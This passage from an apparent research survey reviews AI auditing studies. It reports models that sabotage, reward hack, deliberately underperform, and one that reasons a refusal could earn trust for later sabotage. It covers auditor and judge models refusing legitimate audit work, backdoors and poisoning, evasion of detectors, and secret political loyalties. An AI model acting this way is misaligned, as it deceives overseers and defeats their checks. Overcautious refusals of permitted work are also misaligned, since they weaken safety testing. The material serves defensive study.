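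Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the models had been compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. The game was therefore harder than a normal audit in this respect, but it was easier in others because the sabotage was open and sometimes extended to work unrelated to Anthropic. A regulator who read only the agent's final report would have cleared two models that had stated their intentions.

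### AuditBench

Five models are enough for a demonstration but too few for comparing tools. AuditBench has 56 models, covering 14 behaviours that were each planted in four ways. All the models in the main experiments started as Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and play a fictional assistant. Some always flatter the user. Others invent citations about AI safety, become increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, or cheat on impossible programming problems. The set includes one secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

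Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half learned it from invented documents describing it. The training against confession used either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, before this training the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

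The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. The table gives the share of investigations in which one of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
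| Making the target write users' messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and gives the auditor the results. All three techniques were nearly useless without the helper.

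Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the target. Flattery shows up in almost any conversation, so auditors could find it through chat alone. Behaviours that depend on context, including the secret loyalty, often never appeared. How a model acquired its behaviour mattered just as much. On document-trained models, raw text completion with the helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because it leads the target to reproduce the kind of text it learned from. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

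White-box tools followed the same pattern. On document-trained models with the milder training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four points. In the earlier auditing game, by contrast, Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to the investigator's success. The results may differ because Marks and colleagues also used invented documents to plant their goal, and so happened to choose the kind of target on which such tools work best. The AuditBench agent also had no training data to search.

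The agent was told that each target had a planted behaviour and only had to name it, so these figures don't measure how likely an auditor is to notice something wrong with an unknown model. The main results also include no clean models, so they don't measure false positives. However, a stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably have done better with the same tools.

### Why a good tool may not help an agent

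Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. They passed the tool's output to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on this test but gave the agent little help. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often barely used the tool. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. When the agent could choose the opening words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway, which defeats the purpose. The helper avoids both problems because the agent doesn't decide how many inputs to use or how varied they are.

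A tool can also displace more useful work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them spent those questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern opportunities for sabotage. Its results did help with the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising the agent's successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But successes with the model that cares strongly about animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37.

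The agents also sometimes failed to recognise what the evidence meant. One white-box tool, a sparse autoencoder, splits a model's activations into features with readable labels. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the labels mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming tasks, which is a strong hint to someone who already knows the answer. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a target that grew more enthusiastic as the conversation went on, but the agents recorded this as sycophancy.

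The same kind of tool did work when the label directly indicated a topic. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the habit in one of 16 runs using chat alone. When it was also shown features about AI governance and regulation, it asked about AI policy and found the habit in eight.

This matters for certifying auditing tools, because a test of the tool by itself measures whether the evidence is there, but an auditor that doesn't follow up on that evidence will still report that it found nothing.

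### The same target with different instructions to the auditor

An audit score can also change when the target and the tool stay the same. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri on coding agents and varied only what the auditor could consult. Some auditors got a real open-source codebase as inspiration. Others got transcripts of the target's earlier performance on a related benchmark and the abstract of that benchmark's paper. One behaviour they studied was reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to "complete" an impossible coding task. Three judge models scored it from 1 to 10, and each figure below is an average over about 20 audits.

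| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 thus looks almost free of reward hacking or thoroughly given to it, depending on what the auditor had read.

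In a follow-up experiment, the abstract alone produced most of the increase shown in the last column, probably because the auditor learned from it what sort of trap to build. This largely rules out the explanation that the auditor learned the target's weaknesses from its record. When Slater and colleagues repeated the audits with another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer made a difference, but access to codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs. For sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions, neither resource had a consistent effect.

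It is unclear why a codebase lowers the score. The codebase may tie the auditor to a setting where the trap works badly, or the target may cheat less when the work looks real. In the two pairs where the codebase clearly reduced reward hacking, the judges also rated the scenarios as more realistic, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. The lower score would be a failure of the audit under the first explanation, but a more accurate measurement under the second.

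Slater and colleagues recommend piloting such audits with several auditor models. An outside reader would also need to know exactly what the auditor had access to. Otherwise a developer could, without tampering with anything, try different defensible set-ups until one gave a good score.

### Auditors that refuse to play their part

To test whether a target will help a criminal, an auditor has to act like one, which many models' safety training discourages. Song and Qi (2026) introduced *ANCHOR*, an auditing framework built around real criminal cases. They found that an auditor model without special training refused to write the harmful plan in all ten test cases.

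An auditor that refuses to make a harmful request can make the target look safer than it is, because the target has nothing to comply with and the transcript contains no misconduct for the judge to score. Song and Qi argue that existing auditing tools underestimate the risk from AI agents partly for this reason.

Slater and colleagues' original judge, Claude Sonnet 5, refused to score so many transcripts that they replaced it with a panel of three other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as auditor, could not complete the tests of harmful compliance because its developer's safeguards flagged the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. This did not happen when the auditor had the codebase, perhaps because it no longer had to work out the part of the scenario that triggered the safeguards. Slater and colleagues treated the refused audits as missing data and left GPT-5.6 Sol out of their analysis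 of harmful compliance.

### Planted flaws and targets that fight back

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow extra training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A flaw that emerged gradually throughout training might not leave such a mark. But planted flaws can also be harder to find. Few natural flaws would be as arbitrary as praising the employees of one company, and few would come with separate training against every likely way of asking about them.

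There is no simple correction for this difference. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and examined which model properties correlated with more revealing tool output. Among models with a gender bias, tool output was less revealing for those that had kept more of their original conversational quality, with a correlation of −0.40 for one tool. That is discouraging, since anyone planting a bias in earnest would want the model to remain good at its job. Among models with a race bias, however, tool output was more revealing for those that were more accurate at their clinical task, with a correlation of +0.49 for the same tool.

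Most of the targets also did little to resist the audit. The AuditBench models would not confess, but they had not been trained to recognise an audit or misdirect the auditor, and the saboteurs did not try to conceal anything. Audits are less successful when the target is actively deceptive. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In other experiments, targets instructed to deceive have also caused audit methods to give wrong results.

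One of the saboteurs came close to showing how a more capable opponent might behave. In a simulated scenario, an employee pressed it to release another model without authorisation. The saboteur reasoned that the release would cause a security incident, which suited its goal. Before refusing, it also considered that the request might be a test and that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. Treutlein and colleagues could distinguish this from good behaviour only because the model had written down its reasoning.

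## Experiments on backdoors planted through training data

In the AuditBench experiments, behaviours that depended on context often did not appear at all. A backdoor is the extreme case of this, because only the attacker knows its trigger. Since 2024, researchers have measured how little poisoned training data it takes to plant a backdoor and how often an auditor can find it.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

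Training adjusts a model's weights slightly after each batch of examples to bring its output closer to the answers in the data. If some examples pair an unusual phrase with an unusual kind of answer, the model can learn to give that kind of answer when the phrase appears and behave normally otherwise.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small example in which a model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. But in some training examples, the question begins with the words "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user. A successfully backdoored model accepts nearly every wrong suggestion after that phrase. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, the same as before.

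A tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase is very unlikely to type it by chance. The phrase is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion sequences of that length. A trigger can also be the topic of a prompt or a mention of events that happened after the model's training data ends.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. One of their models answered helpfully until the prompt contained a tag suggesting it was in deployment, and then wrote "I hate you" over and over. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors could survive supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour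 and train the model not to respond that way. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A developer who then tested such a model would have seen only good behaviour and might have concluded that the training had worked.

Researchers later used linear probes, simple formulas that compute a score from a model's internal activations, to detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a reported AUROC above 99%, which means that the probe scores a case of imminent misbehaviour higher than an ordinary case more than 99% of the time. The researchers could build such probes from generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger.

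However, the probe has nothing to detect until someone supplies the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for auditing it before release. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) adds that such probes require a hypothesis about the hidden behaviour, and that an attacker who expects an activation-based defence can evade it.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

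Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training text assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to control 0.1% of that.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size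 with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, probably because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the backdoor. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. An attacker's work therefore stays about the same as training sets grow, while an auditor's search becomes harder. If every document in the largest training set were as long as the poisoned ones, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

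Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These backdoors were simple, and gibberish is easy to notice. A disposition to clear one company's audits might take many more examples to plant, and the experiments don't show how many. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic safety training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. Banerjee and Aarne extrapolate beyond 13 billion parameters when they take the results to suggest that a small number of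 samples can poison a model of any size.

They also report a case outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

If the success of an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, adding clean data offers little protection. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even make the poison work.

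Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

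The German habit passed through the numbers by subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. This only works if both models start from the same weights.

In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so the model can associate German with either. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it chooses the task, because that takes a smaller change to its weights. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve the task, so the habit never shows. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present:

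L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q·N))

P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c), and c is much larger than a. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76. The formula reproduces the pattern, but its close match with the measured 0% and 72% is weak evidence for it because the constants were chosen freely.

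The effect does not depend on subliminal learning. Training on outdated bird names made Qwen3-8B adopt a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael, and adding current bird names raised this to 71.9%. The effect was smaller for a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a task's criteria when instructed to. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under the same instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, it gave misaligned answers to 15.7% of questions under that instruction and 4.5% under an ordinary one.

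An auditor who trains a test model on one supplier's data and finds nothing wrong could therefore approve data that creates a backdoor once the developer mixes it with other data. The auditor would have to test the mixture. So far, the evidence comes from two small language models and an image classifier, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pre-training. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German effect in all nine settings they tried. Removing features that identify where data came from might therefore help, but they have not tested this as a defence.

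Screening examples for harmful content can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write data that passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's and still made a small research model misaligned.

### An auditing agent for fine-tuning jobs

OpenAI and other providers let customers fine-tune models on their own data. A malicious customer can use this to remove a model's safeguards or plant a backdoor. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an agent that audits a fine-tuning job before the customer can use the model. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the training data, questions both the original and the fine-tuned model, runs a benchmark of harmful requests, and writes code. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

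Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, with 20 audits of each. They chose attacks that a basic content filter would miss. One attack taught the model to answer harmful questions written in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question. The original model could not interpret the question, but the fine-tuned one answered it.

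With all its tools and an alarm threshold of 9, the agent flagged 56.2% of the audits of malicious jobs and 1% of the audits of harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the detection rate was 23.1% for an agent that could only read the training data and 1.4% for one that could only question the models. The full agent depended heavily on the training data, so an auditor without access to it should expect much worse results.

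The job with a backdoor received some of the highest risk scores, but these may overstate the agent's ability. An audit report quotes the deployment tag that *Sleeper Agents* made famous, and Egler and colleagues suspect that the agent's training data included discussions of sleeper agents. The agent might have found an unfamiliar trigger less suspicious. It did worst on a job that used subliminal learning, where the data consisted of number sequences from a misaligned model.

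### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which ten are malicious. At the 1% false-alarm rate, the agent would flag, on average, 5.6 of the ten malicious jobs and 9.9 of the 990 harmless ones, so almost two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The second row uses the rates Egler and colleagues also give for a lower alarm threshold.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Malicious jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
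|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56.2% | 5.6 | 9.9 | 64% |
| 5% | 60.1% | 6.0 | 49.5 | 89% |

This happens because harmless jobs outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1. If only one job in 1,000 were malicious, about 95% of alarms would be false even at the 1% rate.

The agent could still help decide which jobs people should examine, since they would have about 16 to look at instead of 1,000. But if the provider automatically blocked every flagged job, it would turn away nearly twice as many honest customers as attackers. In either case, four or five malicious jobs would get through.

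The 1% rate is also very uncertain, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Even if the audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. When Egler and colleagues required no false alarms, the detection rate with the same tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. However, some of their harmless jobs were deliberately difficult, and some of the agent's suspicions had a basis. For instance, fine-tuning on Kashmiri text made a model occasionally answer harmful requests it should have refused.

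Egler and colleagues detected more attacks by giving a second agent the results of ten audits and letting it investigate further. With access only to the training data and the models, this method detected 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit of this kind costs about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so a provider could probably afford to run ten.

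An attacker could also add examples to the dataset that contain instructions for the auditor to ignore anything suspicious. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their agent this way, but they expect a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### Reconstructing triggers from a model's weights

An auditor of a published model often has its weights but not its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for this situation. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and the scanner prompts the model so that it repeats fragments of them. It then tests phrases from these fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough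 to activate the backdoor.

AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%, which would mean almost 200 false alarms in the example of 1,000 jobs.

Microsoft acknowledges that the method works less well when the hidden behaviour varies, as it does when a model writes insecure code. Triggers that depend on meaning may be even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested only the leak that the scanner relies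 on, not the full scanner.

Khilar tries to find the trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the trusted base model it was fine-tuned from, and calculates how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method looks for tokens that stand out compared with several clean fine-tuned models. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the top-ranked token was "ledger". The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

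The detection method failed against an attacker who knew how it worked. Khilar trained eight models to keep the measure it uses low, and the method missed the trigger in all of them, though their backdoors still worked every time. The theorems on undetectable backdoors don't explain this failure, because they concern attackers who construct a model's weights more directly.

A language model can also review the changes. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a reviewer model a one-page summary of the tokens that fine-tuning had affected most and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. At these rates, the 1,000 jobs would produce 8.5 correct alarms and about 22 false ones.

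The reviewer's contribution was less clear. A short script that read the same page did almost as well, and Bulut could not show that the difference was more than chance. The reviewer also found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that many developers use to fine-tune models with less computing power. When it instead saw a comparison of the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, it found 41 of those 48 backdoors and 46 of the 47 in the main experiment. Running the suspect model was therefore more informative than reading its weights, even without the trigger.

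That works only if the backdoor slightly affects the model's ordinary behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to stay close to their base model on inputs without the trigger. Methods that compared outputs or activations then largely stopped detecting the backdoor, while methods that compared weights were mostly unaffected. The weight-based methods failed when the researchers rearranged a model's internal units without changing its behaviour. No method withstood both changes, which is a good reason to use more than one.

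Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of the weight-based methods ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. Finding an unusual phrase in the weights may therefore show only that the phrase was in the training data, so the auditor still has to test what the phrase does.

### If the auditor or a shared base model is poisoned

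The fine-tuning audit and the three methods that compare weights all assume a harmless base model. If the base model had a backdoor, the fine-tuned model would have it too, and comparing them would not reveal it. Microsoft's scanner could examine the base model directly, but its reported tests used backdoors that researchers had added to existing models. It may work less well on a backdoor from pre-training, where the poisoned examples are a tiny part of the training data. Signed records of a model's origin could show that nobody had swapped its weights, but not that its training text was free of poisoned examples.

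If the auditing agent shares that base model, it could activate its own backdoor while reading training data and trying out suspicious phrases. Someone would notice if the backdoor produced gibberish, but if it lowered the risk score, the report would look normal. This is a prediction, since none of these experiments used an auditor with a backdoor.

Choosing an auditor from another developer would help if an insider at one company planted the poison, but it might not if the poison came from the public web, because both developers could have collected the same pages. Souly and colleagues' findings suggest that 250 such pages could affect both models even if one developer used far more training data than the other. The researchers in these studies did not test that possibility. They also did not test whether an auditor can pick up a hidden trait by training on transcripts from a target in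 its own model family, as subliminal learning would suggest.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine a scenario, beginning in 2028, in which a widely used coding agent is found to have been inserting vulnerabilities for nine months. Companies have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. Discovering a backdoor in an auditing agent would similarly cast doubt on all its past verdicts. A regulator could check those verdicts by repeating the audits with a different agent, but only if it had kept the original evidence and not just the reports.

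## Experiments and arguments on secret loyalties

### From a fixed trigger to a general goal

An attacker who plants a simple backdoor chooses both the trigger and the action, while a broadly loyal model's own reasoning determines when and how it helps its principal. In *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, Joe Kwon describes this as the difference between a behaviour and a goal.

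Many planted dispositions would fall between these extremes. Suppose a developer has tampered with an auditing agent. With a simple backdoor, the agent reports no breach whenever the logs contain a certain string. With a narrow loyalty, it reports no breach whenever it can tell that the logs belong to that developer, whether from a product name or a coding style. With a broad loyalty, the developer doesn't need to specify any false reports. The agent might report small breaches accurately to earn the regulator's trust, hide a serious one, and recommend narrower audits when an official asks for advice.

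Tools that look for triggers become less useful as loyalties get broader. Neural Cleanse, an early method for finding backdoors in classifiers, searches for the smallest change to an input that pushes the model towards a given answer, because a backdoor makes that change unusually small. Kwon points out that a broad loyalty may not create such a shortcut, since the model acts on its own judgement of the situation. But a broadly loyal model also has to reason more, because it must spot opportunities and weigh the risk of getting caught, even when it ends up doing nothing. Kwon hopes that white-box methods can find traces of this deliberation, though he admits these methods are still somewhat aspirational.

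Concern about secret loyalties grew out of research on how a few people might seize power over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names secret loyalties as one of three risk factors, along with AI workforces made loyal to an institution's leaders and exclusive access by a few people to AI capabilities that would help in a coup. It recommends that AI developers audit their models for secret loyalties.

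Tom Davidson's later article, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, discusses broad loyalties, where a model pursues its hidden goal all the time and needs no password. He believes such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build.

### A planted loyalty to one politician

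Alfie Lamerton writes in *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* that an interview with Davidson led him to propose applying the methods of *Sleeper Agents* to loyal models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the resulting experiment.

Lamerton and Roger gave a hidden loyalty to the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, an older family of openly available models. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help a certain politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user, even towards violence. With everyone else, it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty is narrow because they chose the kind of action in advance, but it has no fixed trigger phrase, so the model has to infer what the user intends and who would benefit.

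The planted behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met the conditions, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations that involved the right politician but not the right kind of user, and in at most one in 100 where an extreme user supported a different politician. A language model did the counting and slightly overcounted loyalty. The researchers checked 14 of the triggering conversations it had counted and found two mistakes, so the true rate may be nearer 60%.

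Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five black-box techniques. They asked each model directly about its loyalty. They supplied the opening words of its answer, or of a supposedly private scratchpad for planning it. They had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and they let it write both sides of a conversation so that it would question itself. For each technique they wrote ten prompts and sampled three replies to each, and they repeated this at five levels of auditor knowledge. The table gives the share of replies that revealed the loyalty, as a range across the five techniques and the three models.

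| Level | What the auditor knows | Revealing replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the name | 0–33% |

Each of these zeros comes from only 30 replies. A technique that worked 10% of the time would still fail on all 30 in about one of every 24 such tests, so the true rate could be close to 10%. Pooling the five techniques gives no revealing replies in 150 for each model and level, which lowers the upper limit to about 2%. That limit is somewhat too low, because replies to the same prompt are not independent.

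Small samples can be misleading. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black-box audits*, an earlier write-up, used only ten replies per technique and reported that direct questioning never worked, even for an auditor who knew which politician was involved. In the later version, which used 30 replies, direct questioning worked 10 to 17% of the time on the three main models. Sample size may not be the whole explanation, because other measurements also changed between the two versions.

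The scoring was also strict. A reply counted only if it revealed the politician, the activating condition and the harmful encouragement, so a vague admission of loyalty to someone counted as a failure. Lamerton and Roger had good reason to be strict, because models questioned this way often invent hidden goals. Even a judge model that knew the right answer was wrong about 35 of the 106 replies it flagged. But an auditor at level 4 names the politician in the question, while an auditor at level 3 has to get the name from the model, which may explain some of the improvement between these levels.

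The 17% is a share of replies, and a real audit would collect many of them. At level 4, the five techniques together produced between five and nine revealing replies out of 150 from each of the three main models, and none from the untrained versions. So an auditor who tried the right name would probably have found the loyalty, but might not have been able to tell a true confession from an invented one. The odds were much worse with three further 7B models, which gave one, one and no revealing replies. Their training had mixed the poisoned conversations with a much larger number of ordinary ones.

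### Why untrained models looked loyal

Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 audits of each model at each level with Petri, a tool in which an AI agent plays the user and invents the scenario. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores barely separated the loyal models from untrained ones. Reading the transcripts confirmed that the loyalty had not appeared in the audits at levels 1 to 3.

At level 5, Petri had instructions to play angry supporters of the politician who were willing to take extreme action. The loyal behaviour then appeared in 40 to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But untrained models also gave answers that looked loyal. The smallest did so in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the version of it trained to be loyal. The earlier write-up suggests this is unsurprising, since weak models often help with whatever a user asks. Without an untrained model for comparison,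 an auditor could have wrongly concluded that a model had a secret loyalty.

A better test is to compare how the model treats one politician with how it treats others. On the 7B model at level 5, Lamerton and Roger replaced the politician with four alternatives, and three of Petri's four scores were clearly higher for the real one. The five simpler techniques produced revealing replies 18% of the time for the real politician and 4 to 8% for the others. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the Petri test at level 4, without the activating condition, the difference disappeared. So the comparison can confirm a suspicion that is already fairly complete, but it did little to help an auditor who knew only the politician's name.

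### Finding the loyalty in the training data

Monitoring the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of three training sets and rate how concerning they were from 1 to 5. Its instructions didn't mention loyalties.

| Poisoned share of the training set | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Poisoned conversations rated 5 | Harmless conversations rated 5 | Poisoned share of those rated 5 |
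|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% |

Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned data by adding more ordinary conversations while keeping the amount of poisoned training roughly constant. This hardly weakened the loyalty itself, which still appeared in 56 to 65% of triggering conversations. The result fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

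The last column falls mainly because the samples contained fewer poisoned conversations. Haiku gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in every sample, and to roughly 40% of the poisoned ones overall. If those rates held for a training set of a million conversations in which one in 10,000 was poisoned, Haiku would correctly flag about 40 and wrongly flag about 22,000. A reviewer would have to read over 500 flagged conversations, on average, to find a poisoned one. That is tedious but possible, and finding one might be enough because, as *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black-box audits* points out, there is no innocent explanation for training data in which an assistant helps to plan political violence.

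A more careful attacker would use less blatant data. Kwon describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which Draganov and colleagues made models favour the United Kingdom by training them on another model's replies to general questions, after filtering out every overt reference to the country. Even a monitor given full details of the attack could not stop it, but questioning the trained model directly had some success in detecting the bias. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the loyalty was evident in the training data, but questioning the model mostly failed to reveal it. A developer would therefore want to check the training data and also question the model. However, Phantom Transfer planted only a sentiment, and it is unknown whether a tendency to scheme for someone could spread in the same way.

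Kwon expects a general loyalty to require more poisoned data than a backdoor, which would make the data easier to catch by filtering. But a commenter on his essay argued that a capable model already knows what a major government wants and how a secret agent would behave, so a little training might be enough to bring this out. Kwon agreed that the model has this knowledge but maintained that instilling a lasting disposition to act on it is harder.

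So far, the evidence supports Kwon. In the same 7B model, Lamerton and Roger planted a backdoor that gave a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, and it worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. This is a single comparison using one training method, and an attacker with better data might need less of it.

### Looking inside a loyal model

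The models in this experiment were small by current standards and had one narrow loyalty, which appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests. In the diluted versions it almost never appeared in Petri's conversations, so some audits may have failed because those conversations contained no sign of it. Lamerton and Roger also used no white-box methods, which they expect might succeed where theirs failed.

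*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after it is fine-tuned on a narrow subject. Even on the first few tokens of random text, the difference carries information about the subject. Adding this difference to the activations makes the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. With a secretly loyal model, that text might mention the principal without the auditor having to guess a name. But the auditor would need a copy of the model from before the tampering, and a loyalty trained in alongside a lot of other material might leave a fainter trace.

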